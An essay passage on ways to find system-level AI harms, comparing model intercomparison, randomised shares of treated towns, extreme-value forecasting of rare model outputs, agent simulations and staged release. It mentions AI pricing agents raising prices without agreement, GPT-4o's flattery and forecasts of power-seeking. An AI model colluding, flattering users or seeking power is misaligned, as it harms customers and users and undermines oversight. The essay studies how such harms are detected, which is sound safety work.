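Comparing simulations that use identical inputs can't reveal a process that every research group leaves out. An intercomparison of ozone calculations in 1984 would have missed the Antarctic hole, because the standard calculations omitted reactions on cloud particles. Intercomparison can therefore examine thresholds, interactions and slow changes only after somebody has thought of the mechanism and put it into a simulation. Agreement between simulations also doesn't show that they are right. Researchers need to check them against observations, such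 as those of smoke from large wildfires.

### What an AI version would hold fixed

Emmerson and colleagues gave 18 AI models the same test items under fixed conditions. But they tested each model alone, so their results can't show what happens when many operate together.

The studies of AI agents as sellers show why a shared experiment would help. *Who Leads and Who Collects* and the study by Keppo and colleagues differ on how well collusion survives among four sellers, and nobody can tell why, because they used different AI models, markets and measures. In an intercomparison, every group would use the same demand formula, costs, number of sellers and rounds, wording of the instructions, information for each agent and measure of collusion, but a different AI model. In a follow-up experiment, all the groups would use the same AI model and vary the software that connects it to the market, because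 Bichler and colleagues found that this software can also change prices.

The Academies' chain of projects would work for AI too, and no group would have to wait for another's results. One group could measure how often a single agent fails. Another could assume failure rates of 1, 5 and 10% and find out how far failures spread among 1,000 connected agents. A third could assume that a tenth or a half of a country's payments stop, and work out how shops and hospitals would cope.

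Testing AI models raises two problems that climate research doesn't have. An AI model may have memorised a published test during training, which is why Emmerson and colleagues leave results for the original wording of public tests out of their final scores. Organisers would have to keep some inputs secret until the day of the test. Companies also update and retire AI models, so somebody would have to keep the tested version available for others to check the results.

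### Opponents on one panel

Shared inputs only help if the rival groups accept them. One way to win that acceptance is to have the groups agree beforehand on a test and on what each possible result would mean. In the soot dispute, laboratory and university scientists could first state how much fuel they think a fire needs to send soot into the stratosphere, then survey the fuel in one city district together. They would need access to the same data and money from a body with no stake in the answer. According to Ross, university scientists currently learn about the weapons laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

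The UN General Assembly set up a Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War in December 2024, after a proposal by Ireland and New Zealand. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted in favour, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. Under the General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the panel's 21 members serve as volunteers and in a personal capacity. They can commission studies, including simulations, and must work free from political influence.

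The United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war includes scientists from both sides of the soot dispute. *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos and Georgiy Stenchikov, who simulated nuclear winter in the Soviet Union in 1983 and later worked with Robock. It also lists Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

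Cetto (2025), the physicist who chairs the panel, described its three working groups in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*. One covers physical effects, including fires and climate, another covers direct harm to people, ecosystems and farming, and the third covers the knock-on effects on economies and governments. The panel intends to establish where scientists agree and where they need more research. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, expected the final report in 2027, according to *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*.

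The panel seems weakest in fire science, where the Academies found some of the greatest uncertainty. The seven research areas in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* don't include fire science, and no member's listed post is in fire research. The panel will have to commission fire research or get it from outside experts.

The UN panel may also struggle to get data. The General Assembly only "encourages" governments to supply information and money. India and Pakistan abstained in the vote, and no panel member works at an institution in either country, so a survey of the flammable material in Delhi or Lahore seems unlikely. The National Academies committee needed classified information to assess calculations of the smoke from nuclear explosions and their fires, and the UN panel has no right to see such information.

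The panel is largely but not fully independent. Nakamitsu described Ireland and New Zealand as strong financial and political supporters of its work and tireless advocates of nuclear disarmament. She also said of nuclear war that "we must explain why it cannot be won", which assumes part of the answer. Robock and colleagues credit a Princeton University programme and the scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons with influencing the General Assembly's decision. Sébastien Philippe, the panel's scientific secretary, belongs to both groups. None of this makes the panel's eventual findings wrong. If Dubey and Stenchikov both signed an estimated range for the amount of soot, it would be more convincing than anything either camp has published alone.

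A similar panel on AI would need company researchers, their critics, and records of who uses a product and where. Those records could reveal slow changes that short tests would miss.

### Treating different shares of different towns

Suppose a town has 100 job-seekers and 40 vacancies, and a programme coaches half of the job-seekers. Without the programme, 20 people in each half would find work. With it, 25 of the coached people and 15 of the others do. An ordinary trial comparing the two halves would seem to show that coaching raises the chance of finding a job from 30% to 50%. But 40 people find work either way, and the five extra jobs that go to coached people would otherwise have gone to the others.

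Detecting this requires towns where nobody gets the coaching. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, included such towns in an experiment on a job placement programme for young, educated job-seekers in 235 French labour markets. They first randomly chose the share of eligible job-seekers to assign to the programme in each market (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals to assign.

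The two stages allow researchers to measure gains and losses separately. In the invented town, 50% of coached people find work, compared with 40% in a town without coaching, which is a gain of 10 points. Only 30% of the uncoached find work, which is a loss of 10 points. With half the people in each group, the overall effect is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

In the real experiment, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly from taking jobs that eligible job-seekers outside the programme would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit, though a trial within a single town would have made it look like a success.

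A company could release an AI product in the same way. Suppose it has an agent that sets prices for small shops, and that it picks 200 towns with two competing shops each. It draws a share for each town, offers the agent to that share of the shops, and records margins at all of them, including those without the agent. (With so few shops per town, it would group neighbouring towns to get shares of 25 and 75%.) If the agent behaves like the German petrol-pricing software, the average rise in margins depends on the square of the share:

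| Share of shops offered the agent | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 75% | 21% |
| 100% | 38% |

In a pilot covering a quarter of the shops, the company would find a rise of 2.4%. Extending a straight line from there would predict 9.5% at full use, a quarter of the true figure. If the company tested five different shares of the shops, it could see that the effect grows faster than a straight line.

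The number of separate markets limits what such an experiment can detect. Suppose the company forms 200 groups of towns, 40 for each share, and average margins normally vary between groups with a standard deviation of 10%. The difference between two sets of 40 then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/40), or about 2.2 points. A rise of 9.5% would stand out, but one of 2.4% could easily be chance. To detect the smaller rise, the company would need more groups, since recording more shops in each group would help only a little.

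This design is good at finding interactions between units, and it can find a threshold if one of the tested shares crosses it. It can also show how people adapt, if they do so during the trial. It fails when the effect spreads beyond the treated regions. An online product crosses borders easily, and people in a region with a 0% share may use a competitor's AI model instead. With CFCs or smoke in the stratosphere, no region would have been unaffected.

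### Forecasting failures from near misses

When 10,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from tests without failures by measuring how close each one came to failing.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer many times and a dangerous one once. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that each prompt produces the dangerous behaviour. For a particular text, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the text to appear. They then measure how the highest chance rises as they try more prompts.

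The method comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. If p is the chance for a given prompt, Jones and colleagues give that prompt the score

s = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above s falls in a straight line as s rises. They fit this line to the riskiest prompts in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of a million prompts, they find the score that only one prompt in a million should exceed.

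In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the forecasts might look like this:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but someone with the figures in the first two rows could already anticipate the problem in the last.

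Jones and colleagues forecast AI behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, then tested the forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to make them. For the riskiest prompt, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured chance that it would produce the behaviour. That is crude, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model may only need to know whether a failure is likely to happen at all.

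The method assumes that test prompts resemble real ones. This assumption fails if people start using the product in a new way, as when many ChatGPT users began asking for personal advice, or if attackers search for the worst prompt. The method also assumes that the straight line continues far beyond the data. Testers have to choose which behaviour to look for, so the method would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it. Within these limits, the method is well suited to rare events that add up. It can't detect the other four kinds of harm, because it treats each prompt separately.

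### Simulated populations of AI agents

A developer can run a thousand copies of an AI agent together before releasing it, whereas nobody could have set off a thousand bombs over cities to study the effects. Market simulations with only a handful of agents have shown effects that testing a single agent would miss. Prices rose without any agreement between the agents, and mixtures of AI models behaved differently than tests of each model with its own copies had suggested.

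Simulations are most reliable when AI agents represent other AI agents. In a simulated market, for example, the pricing agent can be the same software a shop would use, and only the customers are simulated. Simulations are less reliable when AI agents play voters or job-seekers, because the result then depends on how well a language model imitates people.

A simulation can also warn of a threshold before any run crosses it. Suppose that testers plant a fault in one agent, count how many others fail as a direct result, and repeat this many times to find the average, R. They get 0.3 with 10 agents, 0.6 with 100 and 0.9 with 1,000. Failures die out in every case because R is below 1, but R could pass that threshold with 10,000 agents if the trend continues. The damping of a footbridge can give a similar early warning.

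Large simulations take much more computation than small ones. The experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects* required 176,000 pricing decisions with four sellers in each market, and would require 44 million with 1,000.

Researchers also need something definite to simulate. A common scale of technological readiness runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principle, to 9, when the technology is in full operation. Rahwan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that simulated environments become informative only from about level 4, according to Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. This partly reopens Collingridge's dilemma, since simulation can't help with the earliest choices, when the technology is easiest to change, although level 4 still comes long before mass use.

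Fröhling and colleagues tried a looser method that can begin earlier. They had AI agents list the direct consequences of a technology, then the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society. They applied it to four uses of AI, from chatbot companions at level 9 to an imagined "death app" at level 2, and had 103 risks after removing duplicates. Experts who did the same exercise listed fewer risks, and fewer that affected whole systems, but other experts judged the risks listed by humans more likely. Seven senior specialists added 19 new risks.

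These ratings show which ideas experts find plausible, but they don't show which will come true. Testing the method on past cases is difficult, because an AI model asked to predict the effects of CFCs as if it were 1930 was trained on text about the ozone hole. A longer list of ideas would also have done little to help researchers identify nuclear winter, because they had already thought of smoke but lacked an estimate of how much there would be.

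### Staged release with a stopping rule

The case for learning from use depends on noticing harm while few people are exposed to it. In a staged release, the company gives the product to a small share of users, waits, and then widens access if nothing has gone wrong. The company has to decide how long to wait and how many users to add at each step.

Each wait should be at least as long as the harm takes to appear. The size of each step determines how far use can overshoot a threshold. If harm begins when 20% of people use a product, going from 10% straight to 100% overshoots by a factor of five. Smaller steps are safer but slower:

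| Way of going from 1% to everyone | Number of waits | If harm takes 2 months to appear | If harm takes 2 years to appear | Largest possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold steps | 2 | 4 months | 4 years | 10 times |
| Doubling | 7 | 14 months | 14 years | About 2 times |

Few companies would wait 14 years, so staged release is a poor way to detect slow harms.

A stopping rule states in advance what measurement would halt the release, who takes it and what happens next. A company that sets the rule after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, can easily find a reason to carry on. For the pricing agent, the rule might be to pause if margins in towns with the agent exceed those in towns without it by 5% for two months in a row. Releasing the agent to towns in random order would provide this comparison, because the towns still waiting would serve as controls. Medical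 researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. If a harmless product has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.5% reduces the total to about 5% but makes real harm harder to detect.

Drug regulators have long looked for harm after approval. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few to establish a link. By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 more cases to a national monitoring system, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the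 risk at about 1 in 10,000, and the makers of the next vaccine tested it in about 70,000 infants.

Monitoring worked because the injury was distinct, doctors knew roughly how common it was without the vaccine, and an outside body could act on the reports. The vaccine also stayed the same throughout. AI companies may change a model every few weeks and usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw it.

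### Which practice finds what

| Practice | Rare events | Thresholds | Units affecting one another | Surroundings adapting | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model intercomparison | Weak | Known mechanisms only | Known mechanisms only | Known mechanisms only | Known mechanisms only |
| Joint work with shared data | Yes, if records are large enough | Helps to settle disputes | Helps to settle disputes | Yes, if records are long enough | Yes, if records are long enough |
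| Varying the share of users | Weak | Up to the shares tested | Yes | If people adapt quickly | No |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Simulated populations | Weak | Yes, at the sizes tested | Yes | Depends on how realistic the artificial people are | Weak |
| Staged release | Yes, if people report them | With small steps | Yes, once enough people use it | If people adapt during a wait | Only with very long waits |

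Effects that accumulate slowly are the hardest to find before deployment. The best defence may be to start measuring before release and keep measuring the same thing for decades, as the British did with ozone at Halley. A government could, for example, test each year how many bank employees can still reconcile accounts without AI.

### Delay, false alarms and secrecy

All these practices take time, and delay can do harm even when the danger is real. When RotaShield was withdrawn, rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. The next vaccines arrived in 2006. Delaying an AI product that speeds up medical research could do similar harm. Whoever decides on a delay has to weigh that harm against the harm the technology might do and how easily people could reverse it.

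False alarms are another problem. Past regulation produced few proven ones, though the record is unreliable, and routine screening could produce many more. If 10 out of 200 AI products have a serious effect of scale, and a test detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of harmless products, it will correctly flag 8 products and wrongly flag 19. Only about 30% of the alarms will be real. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy has to confirm each alarm, about 6 real and 2 false ones remain, and 77% are real. But the two tests together miss about 4 of the 10 dangerous products instead of 2. A cheap simulation followed by an experiment in real towns might be sensible, as long as an alarm from the simulation leads to the experiment and not to a ban.

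Commercial secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Companies have reason to hide which customers use their software, what instructions their agents follow and how often those agents fail, since competitors could exploit this information. An independent body could hold the records and publish only the results, much as the Academies' committee examined classified calculations before writing a public report. Companies would still have to hand over the records, and those with a lot to hide would be less likely to do so voluntarily.

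Governments can require some of this information. Germany, for example, made petrol stations report their prices four years before pricing software became widely available.
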